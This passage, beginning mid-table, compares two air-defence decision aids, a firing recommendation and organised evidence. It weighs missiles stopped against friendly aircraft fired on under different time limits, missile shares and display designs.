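| 20 seconds, recommendation | 5 | 36 |
| 20 minutes, organised evidence | 2 | 4 |
| 20 minutes, recommendation | 4 | 9 |

On these assumptions, organised evidence is better at 20 minutes because it leads to fewer errors of both kinds. At 20 seconds, a crew given the recommendation stops 50 more missiles but fires at 27 more friendly aircraft. The recommendation is then the better design unless firing at a friendly aircraft is nearly twice as harmful as letting a missile through.

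The result at 20 seconds depends heavily on the share of decisions the operator can finish. If a clearer display raised that share from half to 90 per cent, then with organised evidence 19 missiles would get through and 16 aircraft would be shot at. Organised evidence would then be the better choice if the two errors were equally harmful. An armed force could measure this share in a simulator before choosing a design.

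The better choice of aid also depends on how many of the tracks are missiles. If only one of the 1,000 were a missile, a crew given the recommendation would shoot at about 40 friendly aircraft, compared with ten for a crew given organised evidence, and would be 50 percentage points more likely to stop the missile. That is about 60 extra friendly aircraft shot at for each extra missile stopped. A crew might therefore want recommendations during a raid and only organised evidence on a quiet day. Software could switch between the two, but the crew would always have to know which mode was on, and confusion about modes contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown.

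Preparation could help the operator who has 20 seconds to decide, without adding a step to the decision. If agreed return routes allowed the software to remove half of the 45 false alerts, the operator using the recommendation would fire at 18 aircraft instead of 36, and would still stop 95 missiles, provided that none came in along those routes.
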